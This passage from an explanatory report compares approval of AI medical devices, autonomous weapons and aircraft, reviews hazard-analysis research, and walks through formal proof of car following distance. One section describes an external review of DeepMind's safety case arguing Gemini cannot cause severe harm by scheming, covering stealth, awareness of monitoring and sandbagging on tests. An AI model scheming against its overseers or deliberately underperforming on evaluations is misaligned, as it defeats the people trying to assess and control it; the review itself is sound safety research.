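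Very few manufacturers test whether their AI makes patients healthier. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5 per cent) to a registered trial. Three had trials whose main measure was an outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life. The researchers found the trials through links in FDA summaries, so they may have missed some, but they would have to have missed hundreds to change this conclusion. Accuracy on stored images may be enough evidence for software that measures an organ on a scan, but it is much less reassuring for software that changes a patient's treatment.

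Even a good trial of the software's decisions can miss faults elsewhere. In 2024, Tandem recalled a phone app used with its Control-IQ pumps. The app kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin. The FDA knew of 224 injuries. The dosing software, which had done well in its trial, did not cause the shutdowns.

### The second approval, inside the hospital

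The FDA's permission lets a hospital buy a device, but the hospital still has to decide whether to use it. Typically, clinicians judge whether it would help their patients. Clinical engineers check whether it works with the hospital's other equipment, who will maintain it and what happens when the network fails. Before any doctor relies on software, the engineers can also run it silently for a few weeks and compare its output with what happened to the patients.

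In England, a health service standard called DCB0160 requires a hospital that introduces new health software to assess the hazards in its own setting. A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician trained in risk management, formally approves the resulting safety case.

Local testing can reveal serious problems. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that many American hospitals had adopted to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When University of Michigan researchers checked it against their own hospital's records, they found that it had missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. A small hospital may have nobody who can run such a check, and would have to trust the manufacturer's figures.

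Some large hospitals build their own AI models, which makes them developer, reviewer and user at once. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He opposes both regulating them as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

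For an insulin pump, the second approval usually happens in a clinic. A doctor prescribes the pump and the patient decides whether to wear it. The patient is both the operator and the person at risk, and can refuse the pump for any reason, unlike a pedestrian who encounters a driverless taxi.

| Group | Part in approving a medical device | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | Review evidence for FDA or a notified body; hold most panel votes; choose devices for hospitals | Verify; advise on panels; can block a device in their own hospital |
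| Formal methods specialists | May supply proofs about the software, though neither FDA nor the EU generally requires them | None of their own |
| Operators | Take part in usability tests, for example of infusion pumps; report faults in service | Advise |
| Affected laypeople | Speak at hearings; represent patients and consumers on panels without a vote | Advise; patients can usually refuse a device for themselves |

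## Who approves an autonomous weapon?

Armed forces mostly regulate themselves, whereas carmakers and device manufacturers answer to outside regulators. In the United States, the Department of Defense decides which weapons it needs, pays companies to develop them, and then tests, approves and uses them. Congress supplies the money and can ask questions, but no independent agency has to approve a new weapon before it goes into service.

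The Department of Defense's internal rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. Its latest full revision, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Some of the 2023 rules may therefore have changed.

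### Six signatures

Three officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development begins: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the country's second most senior military officer. The policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again before it goes to the troops, but the third approval then comes from the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who is in charge of buying and maintaining equipment. At each stage, any one of the three can stop the weapon by refusing to approve it.

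The first review deals mostly with designs and plans. The officials check that commanders and operators will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also check that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will break off the attack or request an operator's input if it can't. Before the second review, the developers must have tested the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to fool it, and shown that they can reprogram it quickly if it does something unexpected.

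A working group advises the senior officials, who have large departments to run. It includes representatives of their own offices, the department's lawyers, its chief AI officer, its head of operational testing and the military's joint staff. Every member must be a federal employee or serve in the armed forces, so a university engineer or a Red Cross lawyer can't join.

The directive requires the department to reduce unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this doesn't mean never attacking anything. It sets no maximum error rate, so the officials who sign decide what is acceptable.

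### Weapons that skip the review

Many weapons don't need the six signatures. One exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, as when a missile homes in on a particular ship. Another covers supervised defences that shoot at objects, such as incoming missiles, when an attack on a base or a crewed vehicle is too fast or too large for people to handle. Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against objects are also exempt, as are some non-lethal weapons for use against equipment. Exempt weapons still go through ordinary testing and legal review.

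The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023. In Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023), the policy analyst Zachary Kallenborn imagines a robot dog that carries supplies and has an automatic cannon to protect itself. If the robot wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them even if no senior official had approved the robot, because a tank counts as an object even with a crew inside.

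The 2023 edition also allows an exempt defence system to be located away from the base it protects. Breaking Defense points out that the network linking such a weapon to its supervisor could fail. The weapon might then save lives by continuing to fire at incoming missiles, or it might fire in error, as American Patriot air defence launchers did in 2003.

The branch of the armed forces that wants a weapon makes the first judgement about whether it is exempt. It must document its reasons and can ask the working group for advice. This resembles self-certification by American carmakers. The categories are also hard to apply. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* notes that many existing weapons fit more than one definition, depending on their mode. The directive deals with part of this problem by requiring review of any non-exempt weapon that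 has an autonomous mode, even if it also has a semi-autonomous one.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change "substantially". This rule leaves more to judgement than the FDA's change plans do, which is risky when engineers may have to update the software every few weeks as the enemy adapts.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the officials responsible for the review can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive it, and the Deputy Secretary alone decides. *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, part of the U.S. Congress's defence act for 2026, requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees within 30 days of a waiver and explain the reason, so the weapon could already be in use when the committees are notified.

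### What the department has reviewed

In 2019, more than six years after the first edition, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions, or any that did had been given waivers. Some programme managers may also have avoided proposing weapons that would need the review.

The department has since become more secretive. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a senior defence specialist saying the process had started, but officials repeatedly refused to discuss any particular weapon.

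Congress responded with *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, which requires the department to list each year the weapons it has approved, refused or exempted by waiver, and those still under review. The first report was due by 31 December 2025. The reports must be unclassified but may have a classified annex, so the department can keep the details from the public.

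Almost three months after that deadline, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) still noted that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed or was developing such weapons. Researchers have no public list like FDA's to compare with later failures, and nobody outside government can find out whether the review has ever stopped a weapon.

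### Lawyers, testers and commanders

Military lawyers review every new weapon, autonomous or not. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires the countries that joined it to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. For example, a weapon that nobody can aim at a specific military target is unlawful in all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined that treaty, but its own rules require a similar review. Each country reviews its own weapons, and most publish little or nothing about the results.

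Safety boards look for possible accidents, and the US Navy has one that examines whether a weapon could arm itself or explode aboard a ship. As with other military equipment, a users' representative must also agree to any serious risk. These checks protect the crew better than they protect people near the target, because a weapon that is safe to store and launch can still misidentify a bus as a troop carrier.

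In operational tests, ordinary troops use the weapon in conditions as close to combat as testers can arrange. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who works separately from the offices that develop and buy weapons, approves the test plans for major programmes and judges the results. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut funding for the Director's office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The cut would weaken one of the few checks by people who did not help build the weapon.

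Finally, a commander decides whether to use the weapon in a particular place. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the requirement for human judgement means that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself without a person approving each shot.

Suppose a drone hunts artillery and, in tests, mistakes one lorry in 500 for a gun. This might never matter in an empty desert, but over a road carrying thousands of refugees, the drone would probably kill some of them on the first day. The senior officials approve the drone with that error rate, but the commander has to know what is on the road.

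### Britain's duty holders

When so many people sign, it can be hard to tell who is responsible if something goes wrong. Britain addressed this problem after a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the manufacturer's safety case had left 40 per cent of the hazards open. The independent adviser had approved that work without reading the manufacturer's reports.

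British military aviation now has duty holders, named officers who are personally accountable for the risk to life in the activities they control. They serve at three levels, from station commander up to the head of the service. A duty holder must keep the risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. An officer who can't has to refer the risk to a superior or stop the activity.

The American officials review a weapon at two points and may have left their posts by the time it fails. A British duty holder's responsibility lasts as long as the aircraft fly and passes to a named successor, so the duty holder has a reason to keep checking whether old assumptions still hold. But this officer also has missions to carry out and may be reluctant to ground the aircraft, which is one reason Britain set up a separate regulator, the Military Aviation Authority.

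Duty holding is mainly a system for preventing accidents. If a British drone crashes into a village, its duty holder is responsible, while the commander who authorised an attack is primarily responsible if it hits the wrong house. An autonomous weapon makes this division harder to maintain, because the same software fault could count as a safety failure or a targeting mistake. A country that buys such weapons would need to decide in advance who is responsible for that fault.

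### Restraint or green light?

Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the American directive inadequate. The directive prohibits no weapon, its review can be waived, and neither edition explains what an "appropriate" level of human judgement is or who decides. It also doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones. The organisation wants a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, and on all autonomous weapons that target people.

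American officials agree that the directive bans nothing. They defend the word "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, because a ship's gun that shoots down missiles needs a different kind of supervision from a drone over a town. The government also argues that automated targeting can be more accurate than human targeting and so kill fewer civilians. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the senior review "incredibly rigorous".

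Critics and supporters mostly agree that the 2023 revision made the approval process clearer. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that it gave commanders and project managers a green light, because they now knew which steps to follow. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 edition, said that the old rules had required a review without explaining how to get one. A former official whose office wrote the revision recalled in War on the Rocks that many people in the Pentagon had believed autonomous weapons were prohibited. Some of the earlier restraint may therefore have come from a misunderstanding, which the revision corrected.

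A clear procedure can make approval easier to seek and still stop bad weapons. Whether this one does both depends on how often the officials refuse weapons or demand changes, which the department keeps secret. Human Rights Watch therefore has good reason to ask for transparency, even if one rejects its case for a ban.

The directive is also only a policy, so the executive can weaken it without a vote in Congress. Senator Ruben Gallego warned in June 2026 that a hasty rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. DefenseScoop reports that he also asked whether the Pentagon's new autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to limiting civilian harm. That month, a Senate committee approved a draft law that would make the review process legally required and create a record of failures and near misses. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails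 on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include such protections in the 2027 defence act.

### The school in Minab

In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the American military used Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that uses AI to help find and prioritise targets. Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike in the war hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children.

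Press reports citing American officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know whether Claude had played any part in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

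These accounts could all be partly true. Software can work as designed and still recommend a bad target if its data is out of date, and a person can approve that target without checking how old the data is. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, nobody outside it can say how much the AI contributed.

The senior review would probably not have prevented the strike. Under the directive, software that suggests targets doesn't make a weapon autonomous if people choose the targets, so no under secretary has to approve using the software with the weapon. Senior officials do approve autonomous weapon systems, but nobody has to approve each target.

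Having a person approve each target protects civilians only if that person has time to check it. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, although many teams can work at once and may have prepared some targets earlier. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon kills, with exceptions for urgent defence. Five seconds might be enough to notice a child on a screen, but it is far too short to find out whether a file on a building is out of date, so somebody has to check the file before the attack begins.

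### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva for years without agreeing on rules. On 21 November 2026, they decided to start drafting some, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to produce a text, but governments have not settled whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

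The conference works by consensus, so a single country can block the result. For now, each government approves its own autonomous weapons under its own rules. The civilians most at risk often live in another country and can't vote for the government that approves the weapon. Military lawyers apply rules meant to protect those civilians, but the lawyers work for the armed forces.

| Group | Part in approving an autonomous weapon | Power |
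|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | Test the weapon; examine its safety and legality; advise senior officials | Verify; advise |
| Formal methods specialists | May supply proofs about the software, though the directive doesn't require them | None of their own |
| Operators | Use the weapon in tests; a users' representative must agree to serious safety risks; commanders authorise use | Can object to serious risks; commanders can decline to use the weapon |
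| Affected laypeople | Civilians at risk have no seat in approving either the system or the target | None |

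## Which faults do domain experts catch, and which do they miss?

In all three fields, domain experts do most of the checking before anyone signs off. They list what could go wrong, look for weak points in the safety case, and weigh evidence from trials and service. Researchers have measured how well experts list hazards and studied how expert panels vote on trial evidence, but they know much less about how well experts review safety cases.

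### A short hazard analysis

Experts usually list hazards with a structured method. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of events that could cause it. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they ask how each component or process step could fail and what would follow. In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the American engineer Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004, they ask when each command that controls a system would be dangerous.

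Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, describe a train door controller that is simple enough for a short STPA:

1. The analysts name the harm and the hazards that could lead to it. A passenger could get hurt if the door is open while the train is moving, closes on somebody, or stays shut in a fire.
2. They draw the controls. The software sends "open" and "close" commands to a motor. Sensors report the position of the door, the position of the train and any emergency.
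3. They ask when each command would be unsafe. The software might fail to open the door in a fire, open it between stations, open it a second before the train stops, or stop opening it halfway.
4. They ask why the software might do this. It might open the door away from a platform because a sensor has failed. But it might also do so with every part working, if the last carriage has stopped beyond the end of the platform and the software checks only that the train isn't moving.
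5. They write a requirement. The software must open a door only if the train has stopped and that particular door is beside a platform, except in an emergency.

Someone who tested the sensor, the motor and the software separately could pass all three without considering the last carriage. The emergency exception needs its own analysis, because passengers who climb out of a smoky carriage may land on a live rail.

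### How much do the methods find?

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had 21 engineering students analyse the train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warning system. The students worked in three groups of seven, and each group used a different method on each system. The groups produced 44 per cent of their safety requirements with STPA, 33 per cent with FMEA and 23 per cent with fault trees. STPA covered 70 per cent of the types of requirement, compared with 60 per cent for FMEA and 30 per cent for fault trees. STPA took 116 minutes on average, FMEA 94 and fault trees 88.

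The first three percentages add up to 100, so they apparently show each method's share of everything the students wrote down, not the share of real hazards it found. The students had little experience of safety analysis. Only one group used each method on each system, so one unusually good group could have changed the result.

Leveson and colleagues had earlier compared STPA with the aviation industry's usual process on an aircraft's wheel brakes. STPA revealed hazards that the usual process missed, particularly ones involving software, human behaviour and operations. Leveson invented STPA, which is a reason for caution, but both comparisons suggest that experts who look only for broken parts are likely to miss hazards that arise when working parts interact.

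### Do experts find the same hazards?

In 2009, two teams of hospital staff in England separately used FMEA to analyse how their hospitals gave patients vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can cause serious harm at the wrong dose. The teams described the same main steps, from the decision to start the drug to the decision to stop it. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists.

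Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared these lists with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. The teams had foreseen the types of 13 of the 22 relevant incidents (59 per cent). Seven of the other nine were missed doses, which neither team had listed, although staff reported them more often than any other failure with these drugs. The teams may have overlooked them because they worked through what staff do, and a missed dose is something staff fail to do. The 59 per cent is only a rough guide, because hospital staff report a small fraction of what goes wrong.

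A senior doctor who read the lists afterwards quickly noticed that they were missing other items, including allergy checks and a record of the patient's weight. But only three of the 56 people the researchers asked for comments replied.

FMEA teams also have to decide which failures matter most, usually by scoring each one from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and how hard it would be to notice, then multiplying the scores. Shebl and colleagues explain why the result can mislead. A failure that scores 3, 8 and 8 gets 192, and so does one that scores 8, 3 and 8, although the first is mild and common while the second is serious and rare. Adding one point for severity raises the first to 256 but the second only to 216. The scores are ranks. An 8 for severity is worse than a 4, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning.

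Experts often score the same possible failure differently. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British radiotherapy centre separately scored 34 possible failures in lung cancer treatment. For 17 of them, the scores differed by more than five points on at least one of the three scales. When the staff met to agree on final scores, they dropped two failures and added four.

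STPA doesn't remove this problem. Analysts first have to draw a diagram of who controls what, and everything they find afterwards depends on it. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes that this diagram varies with the analyst's perspective.

The most encouraging result comes from the chemical industry. Seven European teams from consultancies, research institutes, a university and a government inspectorate separately analysed the same ammonia storage plant. In *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) found that the teams' lists of hazards differed a lot in detail, but every team had identified the most important ones.

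The teams' numbers were much less consistent. Their estimates of how often the connection between a delivery truck and the plant would break ranged from once in about 480 years to once in about 6.7 million years. Their estimates of how far a dangerous cloud would spread from a ruptured tank on a ship ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. The frequency estimates differed partly because teams assumed different lengths for the same pipe, ignored that a pipe was in use for only part of the year, or took different figures from the same database.

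Six of the teams estimated frequencies, and they largely agreed about which accidents were most and least likely. A regulator can therefore put some trust in experts' ranking of familiar hazards, but should be much more sceptical when a safety case gives such a hazard a probability of one in a million.

Engineers have stored ammonia for a long time and know how tanks and pipes fail. Teams analysing an autonomous system would have fewer past accidents to learn from, so they might disagree even about the main hazards.

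### Looking for holes in a safety case

An expert who reviews a safety case has to check that each claim follows from its evidence. Reviewers mostly do this by hand, and it is slow. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), reviewers may have to extract the argument from hundreds of pages before they can judge it, and developers often write as if the reviewer knew the system as well as they do.

Suppose engineers argue in a safety case that a delivery robot is safe on ramps because it has never tipped over. The evidence may be true, but it doesn't support the claim if the robot has never carried a full load down a ramp. Safety engineers call this kind of reason for doubt a defeater. Finding a defeater takes both knowledge of robots and the ability to notice what an argument leaves out, and an engineer can have one skill without the other.

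Some real safety cases contain faulty reasoning. Greenwell, Holloway and Knight examined three safety cases from industry in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* and judged the frequency of logical fallacies to be significant. Three cases are too few to show how common such fallacies are in general. Researchers could plant known fallacies in safety cases to learn how many reviewers catch.

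### How experts vote

The FDA's device panels provide a rare public record of experts weighing evidence. At the 49 meetings that Maisel-Campbell and colleagues studied, members cast 361 votes for approval and 123 against, with 37 abstentions. A majority favoured approval at 43 of them.

Compared with physicians, panel members who were neither physicians nor biostatisticians, such as engineers and epidemiologists, had about 2.4 times the odds of voting against approval rather than for it (95 per cent confidence interval 1.2 to 4.6). Those odds were about 10 per cent higher for each additional meeting a member had attended. Biostatisticians made up 16 per cent of unanimous panels on average, and 11 per cent of divided ones.

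Maisel-Campbell and colleagues suggest that panel members learn to spot a device's shortcomings as they gain experience. That is plausible, but the votes show only how strict members were. The researchers did not check which devices later caused harm, so they could not tell whether the engineers had noticed real faults or had asked for better evidence than a clinical trial can usually provide. The biostatisticians may have helped panels agree by explaining the data well, or other members may have deferred to them.

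In 136 cases, a member thought a device was safe but not effective, or effective but not safe. In 43 of those cases (32 per cent), the member still voted to approve it, and 13 of those votes came from members who were unsure about safety.

Zuckerman (2006), in *FDA Advisory Committees*, describes the same behaviour at meetings between 1998 and 2005. Members strongly criticised the evidence for a product and then recommended it, and some spoke of pressure to conform. Device panels backed 32 of the 39 devices in the sample, most of them unanimously. Zuckerman's organisation is a non-profit that wants stricter reviews, so its choice of examples may be one-sided. Zuckerman also found no difference between the votes of members with clinical, scientific and consumer perspectives. This fits poorly with the later finding about engineers and physicians, so profession may matter less than the odds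 from 2011 to 2016 suggest.

In a 2017 survey of device panel members, *US FDA Advisory Panel Members' Assessment of Premarket Approval Process*, only 28 of 61 thought companies' main trials were frequently well designed. Yet 43 of 62 said they would be more likely to recommend a device if the FDA had already approved another for the same purpose. An earlier panel's mistake can therefore make later panels more likely to recommend similar devices, much as 510(k) clearance can let thin evidence for one device support the clearance of later ones.

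### Why the Nimrod's safety case missed the fire

Engineers finished the Nimrod's safety case the year before a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan. According to Haddon-Cave's review, fuel probably escaped during mid-air refuelling and touched a very hot air duct, which had been close to the fuel system for decades. A central purpose of the safety case was to look for such combinations, but the engineers rated this kind of fire as improbable, even though Nimrods often leaked fuel.

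Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and to explain away the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. When a hot air duct burst on another Nimrod in 2004, the people in charge of the safety case had a clear reason to reconsider the hazard, but they did not.

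A long record without an accident is evidence of safety, but it is weaker evidence about rare accidents than people tend to think. If a fleet flies 300,000 hours without a fire, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fires happen less than about once in 100,000 hours. To show that they happen less than once in a million hours, the fleet would need to fly about three million hours without one.

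More expertise would not necessarily have saved the Nimrod. The engineers knew that fuel is flammable and that the duct was hot, but they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm their belief that the aircraft was safe, and the independent adviser did not challenge them. Leveson recommends that reviewers instead assume a system is unsafe and try to show that it is.

### What Boeing's experts knew

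Boeing 737 MAX crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. In both, a false reading from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets some of a manufacturer's employees check compliance on its behalf while the manufacturer still pays them. The FAA delegated most of the work of certifying the 737 MAX to Boeing, including the assessment of the MCAS software. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, but did not update the safety assessment it had given the FAA.

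Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and respond within four seconds. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Several of the employees who represented the FAA knew about this test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied said they had perceived undue pressure.

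An expert had therefore found the fault years before the first crash. The finding didn't reach anyone who was both independent of Boeing and able to stop the aircraft. A reviewer who depends on the maker may stay silent out of fear, but may also share the maker's assumptions and see nothing worth reporting. Legal protection for employees who speak up addresses only the fear.

There is still a good case for delegation. Boeing's engineers know the aircraft far better than a visiting official could, and an official who checks every seat bolt has less time for new flight controls. The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the work itself. The FAA has also delegated work for decades, and flying became very safe in that time.

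These are strong reasons to delegate checks on familiar parts, where the regulator already knows what can go wrong, but they are much weaker for a new function like MCAS. The FAA would have had to understand the software to know that checking it was too dangerous to delegate, and it relied on Boeing for that understanding. A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to check a manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond before delegating decisions on critical design features.

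### Six outsiders review an AI safety case

AI companies have begun to publish safety cases of their own. In 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. To do so, DeepMind argued, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and also understand its own situation, such as who is monitoring it and how. DeepMind's tests indicated that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities, so it could not cause such harm even if it had such aims.

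Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026). Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months. They had experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing. DeepMind explained its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise they worked from published documents. To avoid influencing one another, they first read the safety case separately and wrote down their doubts. Then they went through it step by step, looking for ways it could be wrong.

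Many of the gaps they found concerned what the safety case covered:

- DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". The reviewers had to choose their own threshold, which was losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.
- The safety case applied to "internal deployment", but it was unclear whether this meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail.
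- It did not specify whether "the model" included the tools, memory and other software that would let Gemini act.
- It was unclear whether harm from a scheming model and a malicious person working together was in scope.
- DeepMind expected the argument to hold for Gemini's immediate successors for about four months. During that time, its engineers would be trying to improve planning and other skills that also make a model better at scheming.

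A reader could agree with every test result and still not know what DeepMind had shown to be safe.

The reviewers also disputed the central premise, that severe harm requires great stealth. DeepMind had supported it partly by claiming that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the reviewers gave two counter-examples. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Employees at both companies caused this harm without having to hide anything, because they had access to a powerful system and the usual checks failed.

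The Knight Capital example is weak because the loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike failure exceeded that threshold. It was an accident, while DeepMind's safety case is about deliberate harm, but if a careless mistake can get past the checks, a deliberate one that looks careless probably can too. The CrowdStrike example therefore undermines DeepMind's reason for thinking that only a very stealthy model could cause severe harm, though it doesn't show that Gemini could.

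The reviewers thought DeepMind's tests moderately supported narrow claims about how Gemini performed on those tasks, but only weakly supported the broader claim that Gemini lacked the abilities being tested in real use. One reason was that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

Some of this criticism may be too harsh. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had published it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a release. They also praised DeepMind for its unusually clear argument and for publishing its tests, which made this kind of review possible.

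The review shows that outsiders can find serious problems in an AI safety case in about four person-months, without running the model. Many were apparent on the first reading, especially to the reviewers with the most experience of AI and safety work. But most were problems with the argument, and the reviewers had no way to find out whether Gemini could scheme.

Experts have a harder time catching faults in AI than in aircraft. Engineers design an aircraft's controls to a specification and can check them against it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training it, and that its behaviour can change with a new prompt or update. An AI expert may therefore know a great deal about how models work and still have little idea what a particular one will do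 next month.

### The faults experts catch dependably

Experts are most dependable when a fault resembles one seen before in their field. They can also be good at finding missing definitions and unsupported claims in a safety case if they read it looking for faults. They are much less dependable at estimating how often a rare accident will happen and at noticing steps that people leave out. They also tend to miss dangers that arise when every part works as designed, unless they use a method for finding such dangers.

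None of the hazard studies measured how often experts raise false alarms, so there is no good estimate of how many of their objections a developer could safely ignore. Even so, whoever signs off should take an expert's report of a specific hazard much more seriously than an assurance that no hazards remain, because other people can check the reported hazard, while the assurance is correct only if the expert missed nothing.

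## What can formal proof guarantee, and what escapes it?

A formal proof can rule out a particular failure in every situation that a model allows, including situations nobody thought to test. Expert review and testing can't do this, because an expert may overlook hazards, and a car that has braked safely a million times could still fail on the next attempt. But a claim about every case is also easier to undermine. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that a person can confirm a bug report by looking at it, whereas one mistake in the definitions behind a proof can invalidate the whole result.

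### Proving that a car keeps its distance

In 2017 Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems, published a set of mathematical driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One rule sets the minimum distance a car must keep from the one ahead, and its proof is short enough to go through in full.

The model is two cars in one straight lane, each with only a position, a speed and an acceleration. The specification is that the rear car never touches the front one. The numerical assumptions are that both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and that the rear car takes half a second to react, during which it may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². It then brakes at 4 m/s² or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s².

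The worst case is that the front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car speeds up until it reacts and then brakes as gently as the assumptions allow:

1. In half a second the rear car covers 10 metres, plus 0.25 metres because it is accelerating. It is now travelling at 21 m/s.
2. Braking from that speed takes 21² ÷ (2 × 4) = 55.1 metres, so the rear car stops about 65.4 metres from where it started.
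3. The front car stops in 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 metres.
4. The gap at the start must therefore be at least 65.4 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

The rear car is the faster of the two until it stops, so the gap is smallest at the end and the proof only has to compare the stopping points. Any milder behaviour leaves more room. For a rear car at speed v and a front car at speed w, the general formula is

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² ÷ 2b − w² ÷ 2B

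where t is the reaction time, a is the worst-case acceleration, b is the rear car's weakest braking and B is the front car's hardest.

A person can check this in a few minutes, but proofs about real software can run to millions of lines, so a computer has to check them. In 2016 Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff verified a similar definition of safe distance in Isabelle, a proof assistant. A proof assistant accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The part that does the checking is small enough for people to examine closely. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it therefore doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense while attempting a proof, because the checker will reject it and the AI can try again.

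### When an assumption is false

Suppose it rains and the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s². It now needs a gap of 58.8 metres. If it still follows at 40.4 metres and the front car brakes hard, the rear car hits it at 10.5 m/s (38 km/h). The proof contains no error, but it assumes the rear car can brake at 4 m/s², which is false on the wet road.

The other assumptions matter too:

| What differs from the original assumptions | Distance needed |
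|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.4 m |
| The front car is travelling at 18 m/s, not 20 | 45.1 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| The rear car takes a full second to react | 56.5 m |
| Rain cuts the rear car's braking to 3 m/s² | 58.8 m |
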